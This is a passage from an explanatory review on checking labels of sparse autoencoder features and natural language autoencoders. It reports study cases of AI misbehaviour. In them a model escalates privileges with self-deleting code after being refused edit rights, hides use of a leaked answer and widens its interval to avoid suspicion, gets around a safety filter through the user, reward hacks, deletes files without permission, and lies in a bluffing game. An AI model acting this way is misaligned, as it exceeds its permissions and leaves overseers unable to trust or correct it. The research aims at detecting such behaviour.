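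The model showed awareness of testing in 7.6% of its turns in simulated conversations, judging by the verbalizer's descriptions and the model's own statements. Most of this awareness was unspoken. The figure was 0.3% in about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions. But the simulations included a suicidal user and an attempt to buy uranium, situations that rarely come up in coding sessions, so part of the difference could come from how dramatic the scenarios were. Anthropic notes that the rate might be higher in real conversations where more is at stake.

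### Deception and concealment

For Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic also searched for SAE features with contrasting pairs of texts. An automated system wrote the pairs for a list of concepts, including deception and distress. For Mythos Preview, the researchers then recorded each feature's maximum activation on samples of the model's training transcripts and flagged a transcript if the value was in the top 1% of a reference set. A language model grouped the flagged transcripts, and the researchers dropped groups in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction. People read the most worrying groups. This use of a label is fairly safe because the label only has to help find transcripts worth reading.

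Using the label to explain what the model was doing is riskier. In one test, a software tool gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492 to a mathematics problem. The correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected that the model was deliberately misleading the user. They then traced which features had produced the answer and found that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this result had outweighed the tool's.

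The deception features were active on the tokens after the number. Anthropic concludes that the model wasn't trying to deceive anyone when it inserted the correct answer, but then recognised its report as misleading. Since features for false information and deliberate errors were also active, "false statement" fits the active features about as well as "deception". Without the trace, the researchers might have reported that the model lied deliberately.

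The two most serious examples come from early versions of Mythos Preview. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it added code to a configuration file, where the code would run with higher privileges and then delete itself. In the other, the model accidentally saw the answer to its task in a database. It submitted the answer without disclosing this and widened its confidence interval so that the result would not look suspicious. Features labelled "strategic manipulation" were active in both cases, along with others for concealment or avoiding suspicion.

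The behaviour is good evidence of concealment, especially in the second case. The features add less evidence than they seem to, because the model also wrote about what it was doing. It called the first method "sneaky" and wrote that the interval in the second should be "tight but not implausibly tight". A feature that responds only to text about avoiding suspicion would also have been active.

Anthropic accepts this kind of explanation elsewhere in the same study. When the model answered questions about its own situation, features labelled "fake smiles" and "hidden struggle" were active. The researchers think these features may have reflected the literal content of the text, since the model was writing about not wanting to pretend to be content.

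The evidence is stronger when the text gives no such cue. In another session, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model then planned to have the user add the setting later. Features for secrecy and evasion were active, although the model's text mentioned neither. However, the activation verbalizer's output suggested that the model considered its solution legitimate. The researchers conclude that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, but not a belief that this was wrong.

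Steering such features can also do the opposite of what their labels suggest. In a session where Mythos Preview was searching a computer's memory for passwords and other credentials, the researchers amplified a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". The model searched less because it stopped and refused more often. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search, but the model pursued the task by ordinary means instead. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky act and disapproval of it.

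### Emotions or situations

The Mythos Preview study also used emotion directions derived from stories, as in the earlier work by Sofroniew and colleagues. In one session, the model tried to prove an inequality that has no proof. The "desperate" direction became more active as its attempts failed, and less active when it settled for a trivial special case. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" directions then rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect final proof. Anthropic also saw the "desperate" direction become more active before other undesirable behaviour, including reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored.

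In coding sessions, however, negative emotions seemed to reduce bad behaviour. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or character traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" had the opposite effect.

Anthropic calls these representations functional emotions because they influence behaviour. Its researchers caution that the representations apply to any character in the text, including the user, and that they reflect the immediate context more than a lasting mood. The researchers don't treat the readings as evidence for or against subjective experience.

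Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that "emotion" may be the wrong label. On her first hypothesis, the model has internal states that work like emotions and drive its behaviour. On the second, the model represents the kind of situation it is in, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether it can undo its actions, and then does what is typical of that situation. People use emotional language to describe situations, so stories about desperate characters would also yield a direction for having no way out. Because Sofroniew and colleagues chose the emotions in advance, their method can't find parts of the model's representation that are unrelated to all of those emotions.

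The checks in the original emotion study don't rule this out. For instance, raising the dose of a painkiller increased both the danger of the situation and the fear a person would feel. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledged that details of their story settings might partly explain their directions. Peiris replies that the problem affects any method that starts from human emotional categories, however carefully someone writes the stories.

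Her evidence for the second hypothesis is suggestive but not decisive. Paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is a trait, yet both made the model more careful. This would make sense if both directions represent situations that call for care, but an emotion and a trait can also have the same effect for different reasons. Peiris considers it anomalous that "satisfied" rose when the proof was wrong, but people also feel satisfied when they wrongly believe they have succeeded.

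Peiris also cites a steering experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues, in which adding the "desperate" direction increased reward hacking even though the model's text didn't sound desperate. The result raises doubts about the label but also shows that the direction affects behaviour. Later in the paper, she describes the same experiment as changing the model's tone but not its behaviour, which is the reverse of the result.

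Her deciding test uses the two concealment episodes, for which Anthropic reported SAE features but no emotion readings. She adds a test on the episodes of repeated failure, for which it reported emotion readings but no SAE features. The hypotheses lead to different predictions:

| Measurement | If emotions drive behaviour | If situations drive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion directions in both concealment episodes | Active in step with the concealment features | Flat or neutral while the concealment features are strongly active |
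| Emotion directions in the self-deleting code episode | Active while the model builds the code and while it hides it | Active while it builds the code, flat or neutral while it hides it |
| Features for reward hacking during repeated failure | Active only after desperation rises | Active before desperation rises or at the same time |

The test would show whether someone who monitors emotion directions would notice concealment, which is important in practice, but it might not settle which label is right. Flat readings could mean that concealment involves no emotion but desperation still drives reward hacking. Active readings would also fit the second hypothesis, since stories about hiding a misdeed often mention fear or guilt. Peiris also assumes that the labels of the concealment features are correct, though they could be wrong for similar reasons.

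A crossed design would test the "desperate" label more directly, using stories about calm people with no way out and desperate people with plenty of options. The direction tracks emotion if it is active only for the desperate characters, and the situation if it is active only for those with no way out.

### Lies that the deception features missed

The opposite problem is a feature labelled "deception" that is inactive when a model deceives. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted a party game in which players have secret roles. They gave each model an invented record of six rounds in which it was the hidden leader of the Fascist team. The other players then asked which side it was on. The game had a rule against lying but no way to enforce it, and an honest answer would probably lose the game. They ran 2 to 30 trials with each of 38 models, and every model lied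 at least once.

The researchers used SAEs only for Gemma and Llama models, so the findings about features cover far fewer models. For Gemma, they used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs with automatic labels. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one feature, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active.

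The researchers used Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to turn more than 100 deception-related features up or down. In a version of the game with snails and slugs instead of political parties, the model kept claiming to be a snail. Steering did work for simpler topics. For example, the researchers could stop the model from mentioning bananas by using a banana feature.

DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that either the automatic labels are wrong or no single feature represents strategic lying. A third explanation is that the labels are roughly right, but the features respond to text about deception rather than to the act of lying. A model that falsely claims to be a Liberal writes nothing about deceiving anyone, and an honest Liberal would give the same answer. The model may also represent the lie as an ordinary move in a bluffing game. The secrecy feature fits this explanation, because players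 have secret roles whether they lie or not.

In a second test, activations without labels seemed more useful. The researchers combined phrases from earlier work on insider trading into 149 prompts and sorted Llama 70B's answers by whether it made the illegal trade, found it but didn't make it, or refused. They compared trades with refusals using all the features of two SAEs, one for Llama 8B and one for Llama 70B. In both SAEs, the activations for the two groups formed visibly separate clusters. DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that the overall pattern of activations can help assess risk even when individual labels fail.

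This test doesn't show that unlabelled activations could have detected the lies in the game. An illegal trade is misconduct but not in itself a lie. The researchers list four of the features that best separated the groups in the smaller model's SAE, with labels about quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, trading transactions and code for executing trades. An answer that makes a trade contains an order and a refusal doesn't, and prompts that lead to trades may differ in wording from those that lead to refusals. The clusters may therefore separate trading from not trading and carry no information about honesty.

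### Deception features and claims of consciousness

The main conclusion of one study on whether models claim to be conscious depends heavily on labels for deception and role-play. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models to focus on their own focus and keep feeding their output back into their input, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. Six of the models described an experience in 96–100% of 50 trials, and the seventh in 66%. After other instructions, such as to write about the Roman empire or about consciousness as a concept, six models almost never described one, but Claude 4 Opus did in 100% of trials even without any preparation.

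These reports could be role-play. To test this, Berg and colleagues chose features from the Goodfire SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, with labels such as "acts of deception and dishonesty" and "the assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". They gave the model the same instruction to focus on focus, steered two to four of these features at a time, and asked whether it was conscious. It said yes in 96% of trials with the features suppressed and in 16% with them amplified. They argue that if the claims were role-play, amplifying the features should have made the claims more common. They suggest that the model may instead be role-playing when it denies having experiences, but they don't claim that current models are conscious.

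The argument works only if the features control honesty, as their labels suggest. To support this, Berg and colleagues steered the same features while the model answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The average truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. Both scores come from steered models, so the gap alone doesn't show whether suppression made the model more truthful or amplification made its answers worse. A low score also doesn't establish deception, because a model can repeat a misconception without deceiving anyone.

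One objection is that developers train chatbots to deny being conscious, and suppressing the features might just weaken this training. Berg and colleagues reply that the same steering produced no claims of experience after any of the control instructions, and did not systematically change how the model handled violent, sexual or other content that its training discourages. This makes a general weakening of the model's training unlikely, but they acknowledge that a narrower effect is possible, and that testing for it would require models without such training. They also concede that the model may imitate human descriptions of inner experience without representing this as role-play, in which case the role-play features would provide little evidence about whether the claims are genuine.

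The features may instead respond to the topic of pretence. The label of one feature describes role-play that conceals an artificial nature. Amplifying that feature could make the model's own artificial nature more prominent and trigger the standard denial, much as amplifying "unsafe and risky code" led Mythos Preview to refuse. The model would then be neither lying nor acting when it gave the denial. This explanation doesn't account for the lower scores on TruthfulQA, unless amplification also damaged the answers.

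The snail game gives another reason to doubt the label. One of the features Berg and colleagues used is labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". In the game, DeLeeuw and colleagues steered a feature with the same label in the same language model, apparently from the same SAE, and the model kept lying whether they turned the feature all the way down or all the way up. They knew which answer in the game was true, but nobody knows the true answer to the question about consciousness, so we can't tell from a change in the model's answer to that question whether the feature made it more honest.

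## Checking a label before relying on it

A researcher who has a candidate feature and a label for it can test the label in seven ways. The table lists them roughly in order of cost, counting people's time as well as computing:

| Test | What it rules out | What failure looks like | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read activating passages from a broad corpus | Labels that fit only the probe texts | Most passages have nothing to do with the label | How many relevant texts the feature misses |
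| 2. Add rival categories and change the contrast set | Labels that depend on one comparison | A rival scores as high, or the score collapses | Anything about rivals nobody thought of |
| 3. Separate the meaning from the wording | Labels that mistake typical words for an idea | The words alone activate the feature, or the idea in other words does not | Whether the model uses the feature |
| 4. Measure sensitivity | Features that miss many texts of the kind they respond to | New texts of that kind leave the feature inactive | Whether the label is right |
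| 5. Try other languages and scripts | Labels that hold only in English | A translation leaves the feature inactive | Whether another feature takes over |
| 6. Compare with the effect on outputs | Labels that describe the input but not the effect | Steered text doesn't match the label | Which texts activate the feature |
| 7. Allow several descriptions | One label for a feature with several uses | The descriptions have little in common | Whether they share something nobody named |

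The first three checks need only a corpus and a few dozen new texts, so there is little reason to skip them. The example below uses the invented feature from earlier, which responds to questions but was labeled "anger". Its counts are also made up.

### Reading passages without knowing the category

The easiest test is to run the SAE over a broad corpus, such as web pages, and read passages that activate the feature. The reader shouldn't know the category, because people easily find themes in lists of sentences, as the BERT study showed, and someone who expects anger will probably find some. The passages should include moderate and weak activations, along with some inactive passages for comparison.

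For the question feature, the researcher divides the activating passages into thirds by strength, draws 20 from each third, and adds 60 passages on which the feature is inactive:

| Passages | Number | With a direct question | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest third | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Middle third | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| Weakest third | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Inactive | 60 | 1 | 4 |

The reader, who doesn't know about the anger category, writes "questions". A second person then counts the angry passages and finds four among the active ones and four among the inactive ones, so the feature's activation doesn't help predict anger in this corpus. Eight of the passages with the weakest activation contain no question. If several of these are forms with blanks to fill in, the feature may respond weakly to anything that calls for a reply.

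A web corpus may also contain little of the kind of text the researcher is studying, such as conversations with a chatbot. In that case, the researcher should read passages from both the web corpus and a source of that text.

### What a detection score measures

Detection scoring, which EleutherAI uses to rate automatic labels, quantifies this kind of reading. A language model reads the label and a mixture of texts, some of which activate the feature, and picks out the ones it thinks do. The score is the share of texts it classifies correctly. The method takes little enough compute to run on thousands of features, but the score depends heavily on where the texts come from.

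Suppose the judge gets the label "anger" and the 30 original probe texts. It marks the ten angry texts as active and the other 20 as inactive. The feature is active on eight of the angry texts and two of the others, so the judge is right about 26 of the 30, or 87%. New texts by the same writer in the same three categories would give about the same score, even though they are held out. Eight of the 120 web passages are angry, and the judge marks only those as active. It is right about four of the active passages and 56 of the inactive ones, or 60 of the 120, which is no better than guessing. With the label "question", the judge is right about 109 of them, or 91%.

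The inactive texts matter just as much. If they are random passages, a vague label can score well, because few of them resemble the active texts even loosely. A harder and more useful test includes near misses, which for the label "question" could be requests and sentences that merely contain "what" or "who".

### Rival categories and changes of wording

The contrast set should now be changed to test the reader's label against the original. The feature activates on angry texts 70 percentage points more often than on joyful and neutral ones, but 20 points less often than on calm questions.

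"Question" also needs rivals. A question usually asks for information and expresses uncertainty, so the feature might respond to either. The researcher writes 20 texts for each of these categories. To separate the meaning of a question from its usual wording, the researcher also writes questions without the usual signs and sentences that have the signs but ask nothing:

| Texts | Example | Active |
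|---|---|---|
| Calm questions | What time does the library close? | 20 of 20 |
| Angry statements | You left the gate open again. I'm sick of this. | 1 of 20 |
| Requests | Please tell me when the library closes. | 3 of 20 |
| Uncertain statements | I'm not sure when the library closes. | 2 of 20 |
| Questions without a question mark or question word | is the library open today | 17 of 20 |
| Rhetorical questions | Who needs a library that never opens? | 19 of 20 |
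| Question marks without a question | The painter (born 1452?) left no letters. | 2 of 20 |
| Question words without a question | I know what time it closes. | 1 of 20 |
| Reported questions | She asked when the library closes. | 4 of 20 |

The feature seems to follow the grammatical form of a direct question. Neither a question mark nor a question word is necessary or sufficient to activate it. It doesn't track the wish to know something, because it is active on rhetorical questions and mostly inactive on requests. The label becomes "direct questions, including rhetorical ones".

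These counts are still rough. If the feature is active on 17 of 20 texts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. The tests also cover only the alternatives someone thought of, so Ma and colleagues had a language model look for counterexamples.

### Sensitivity

A researcher who relies on a feature to find harmful requests needs to know how many it misses, and can't learn this from the passages that activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 short activating passages for each feature, including the ten with the strongest activations, and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. They left labels out of the prompt because including them made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

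Tian and colleagues applied this to a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features they tested had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features whose automatic labels scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on no more than a fifth. They describe this as many interpretable features with poor sensitivity, although 82 is only 6% of the group. The share in the whole dictionary could well be higher, because they had excluded 79% of their sample for being too rare or for often becoming inactive when the passages were cut short.

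A low score could also mean that the language model wrote bad imitations. People checked this by comparing texts with a feature's activating passages, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the imitations that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from those passages, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. The imitations were therefore good, and the features had failed to activate on them.

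Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Absorption, which is more common in larger dictionaries, would produce this pattern.

Ten texts are enough to estimate average sensitivity over many features, but too few to judge a single feature. A feature with a true sensitivity of 70% would be active on five or fewer of ten texts about 15% of the time, so someone who depends on a single feature should use 50 or more. High sensitivity is also not evidence that a label is correct. The question feature would score close to 100% whether the researcher called it "question" or "anger", because a language model that saw its activating passages would write more questions either way.

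### Other languages and scripts

If a label names an idea, the feature should respond to that idea in any language the model understands. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A simple rule converts one alphabet into the other, so the two versions of a sentence have the same words and meaning.

The study used 300 sentences from news, travel and children's texts, in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. It selected features of Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose automatic labels described content. It then counted how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence:

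| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features failed to activate on Serbian text about four times as often as on an English paraphrase. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" activated on every version of a sentence about a visually impaired skier except the one in Serbian Cyrillic. The study suggests that features work best on the forms of text a model saw most in training, and Serbian Cyrillic is rare on the web.

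The comparison between English and Serbian is less clear than the one between the two alphabets. The selection required each feature to be active on both an English and a Russian version, which favours other versions in those languages, and the study describes its cross-language figures as upper bounds. The comparison between alphabets doesn't have this problem, since selecting features with Russian text should, if anything, have favoured Cyrillic.

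The study also measured activations only at the last token of each sentence. A feature for Olympic athletes could have been active on the skier's name but inactive by the end, so some misses may reflect word order. Taking the maximum over all tokens would probably lower the miss rates, although the study found that last-token activations separated related and unrelated sentences most clearly. A more general feature might also have been active in place of the missing one, but the study didn't examine this.

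The labels are still useful. The active features of an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase had a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences, so many features do follow meaning across languages. But someone who has tested a deception feature only in English should say so in the label, especially if the feature is meant to monitor a model that people use in other languages.

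### Effects on the model's output

The tests so far concern the texts that activate a feature. A feature also changes what the model writes, which can be about a different subject. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates on text about business competition and makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, the activating text and the effect on output suggest expressions like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

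They compared three ways of getting a description. The usual one shows a language model the passages that activate the feature most. Another, called VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for each possible next token. This takes only one matrix multiplication and gives a list of the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses most. The third, TokenChange, amplifies the feature on 32 random passages and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

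Each description then went through two tests. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model being studied continued openings such as "I think", then repeated this with each of two random features. A judge tried to pick which of the three sets of continuations matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

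Across more than 12,000 features and neurons in four models, descriptions based on activating passages did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test, sometimes by as much as 30 percentage points. Combining the methods generally gave the best results on both. Both tests are lenient. A description passes the input test even if the feature is only slightly more active on sentences that fit the description than on others, and a vague description can pass the output test because two random features will usually produce text about something else.

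For the question feature, the researcher has the model continue 30 short statements, such as "The library is on Main Street." The researcher then repeats this with the question feature amplified, and with a random feature amplified just as much:

| Continuation | No steering | Question feature | Random feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins like an answer ("Yes", "Because") | 1 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
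| Contains a question | 5 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Sounds angry | 1 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Amplifying the feature makes the model write answers rather than questions. This makes sense, since a question is often followed by its answer, but a researcher who had only steered the feature might have labelled it "answers". The revised label drops "anger" and describes both what activates the feature and what amplifying it does: "active on direct questions in English, including rhetorical ones and those without a question mark; makes an answer more likely to follow".

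### Several descriptions for one feature

Some features may have no single good label. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that gives each feature five labels. PRISM takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of the feature's average activations, spread evenly over that range so that the very strongest don't dominate. It turns each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning and sorts the vectors into five clusters. A language model then describes each cluster from its 20 most strongly activating excerpts. If the five descriptions are very different, the feature probably responds to several things. For example, an earlier study had called one GPT-2 XL neuron possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

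To score a description, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write texts that fit it and computed the AUC of the feature's activations on these texts against ordinary ones. They also tried this with descriptions taken at random from other neurons of GPT-2 XL:

| Descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's own | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |
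| From clusters of random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |

The best of five wrong descriptions reaches an AUC of 0.65 here, so that score is weaker evidence for a label than it looks. Anyone who tries several labels and keeps the best should also try as many labels from other features and keep the best of those, to see how high a wrong label can score. The neurons' own descriptions also averaged only 0.65, so many of them fit rather poorly.

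PRISM makes five clusters even if a feature has only one meaning. For the question feature, the clusters might be interviews, quizzes, advice columns, court transcripts and lists of frequently asked questions. The feature could seem to have five meanings unless someone noticed that all five clusters are full of questions. The method is most useful when a label fits some activating passages well and others not at all, because the clusters then show what the label leaves out.

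### Natural language autoencoders

All of these tests start from a proposed label. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) generate candidate labels that don't depend on the researcher's categories. Anthropic's researchers introduced NLAs in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026).

An NLA consists of two language models. The activation verbalizer writes a short description of one activation vector. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards both models for making the rebuilt vector close to the original. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the researchers can't check a description directly because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so they check the reconstruction instead. After training, the rebuilt vectors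 accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

The NLA's descriptions can mention things that no one would have chosen as a category. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and before the text gave an obvious reason to. The researchers therefore suspected that the training data included examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they later found such examples.

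In another test, the researchers used a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers. Automated investigators with an NLA could identify this motive without access to the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help. They had features for some of the model's habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

The descriptions that natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce contain many false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives Anthropic's own figures for Opus 4.6, which show that 64% of claims about the theme of the text were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about particular names and 24% of claims about details. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic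 released for open models and found that between 76% and 93% of claims either contradicted the preceding text or had no support in it. The descriptions were still informative, since a judge who saw only the description could pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Some of the unsupported claims may also be right about the model, because a correct statement about what it plans to write next might have no support in the text so far.

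Better reconstruction doesn't solve this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three smaller models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction criterion itself is flawed, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

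The best evidence for this argument comes from an experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. Before the main training, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns from examples in which Claude reads a text and guesses what a model would be thinking at that point. When the experimenters told Claude to make only false statements in these examples, the finished NLA still accounted for 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for a normal one. But 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Only 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims were plausible, down from 21% before the main training. Other additions to the examples did disappear. The experimenters had ended every description with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and it was gone after about an eighth of the training. It was the same for every activation, so it didn't help with reconstruction.

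These results come from a small model, and Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made the descriptions considerably more accurate by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For now, the most reliable claims are those about general themes and those that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

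An NLA normally describes everything present at a token, which may involve a hundred features. To get a label for one feature, Neuronpedia passed the feature's direction to the verbalizer in place of an activation. Sometimes the description matched the texts that activate the feature. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* used the NLA of one model to describe 45 features of another. In most of the examples it shows, the description preserved the feature's meaning, but the NLA described a feature for food and recipes as one for preparing mushrooms.

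Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained models to describe features, using ones that already had good automatic labels. On new features, the descriptions agreed with the existing labels 56% of the time for the largest model at an early layer and 7% of the time for the smallest model at a late layer. The training labels came from the passages that activated each feature most strongly, so the models could also learn the errors typical of such labels.

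An NLA's description is therefore useful for suggesting rival labels, but unreliable for choosing between them. If the NLA describes a supposed anger feature as "a question awaiting a reply", the researcher can test this by writing calm questions and checking whether the feature activates on them.

### What to report

A reader can judge a label only if the researcher reports how the search produced it. For the question feature, a short report could look like this:

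| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and SAE | Model name, layer 20, dictionary of 65,536 features |
| Texts | 10 angry, 10 joyful and 10 neutral texts in English, all by one writer; full texts attached |
| Contrast set | The 20 joyful and neutral texts; later 20 calm questions |
| Score | Share of category texts that activate the feature minus share of contrast texts, using the maximum over all tokens; +70 points, or −20 against calm questions |
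| Features examined | All 65,536; 140 scored at least +70, compared with 6 on average after shuffling the categories |
| Rival labels tested | Question, request, uncertainty, question mark, question word; counts attached |
| Original label | Anger |
| Revised label | Active on direct questions in English, including rhetorical ones and those without a question mark; makes an answer more likely to follow |
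| Not tested | Sensitivity, other languages |

The report should include the full texts, because a reader may notice a confound the writer missed, such as the eight questions among the angry texts. It should also give the number of features examined, which helps the reader judge how many high scores to expect by chance. If the researcher looked at only the top 20 of the 140 candidates, or stopped at the first one that fitted, the report should say that too.

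The report should include the rejected labels as well as the final one. The label "question" is much more convincing if readers know that the feature stayed mostly inactive on requests, uncertain statements and stray question marks. If the researcher tested no alternative labels, it is safer to report only the comparison, for example "more active on these ten angry texts than on these 20 others", and leave the feature unlabeled.
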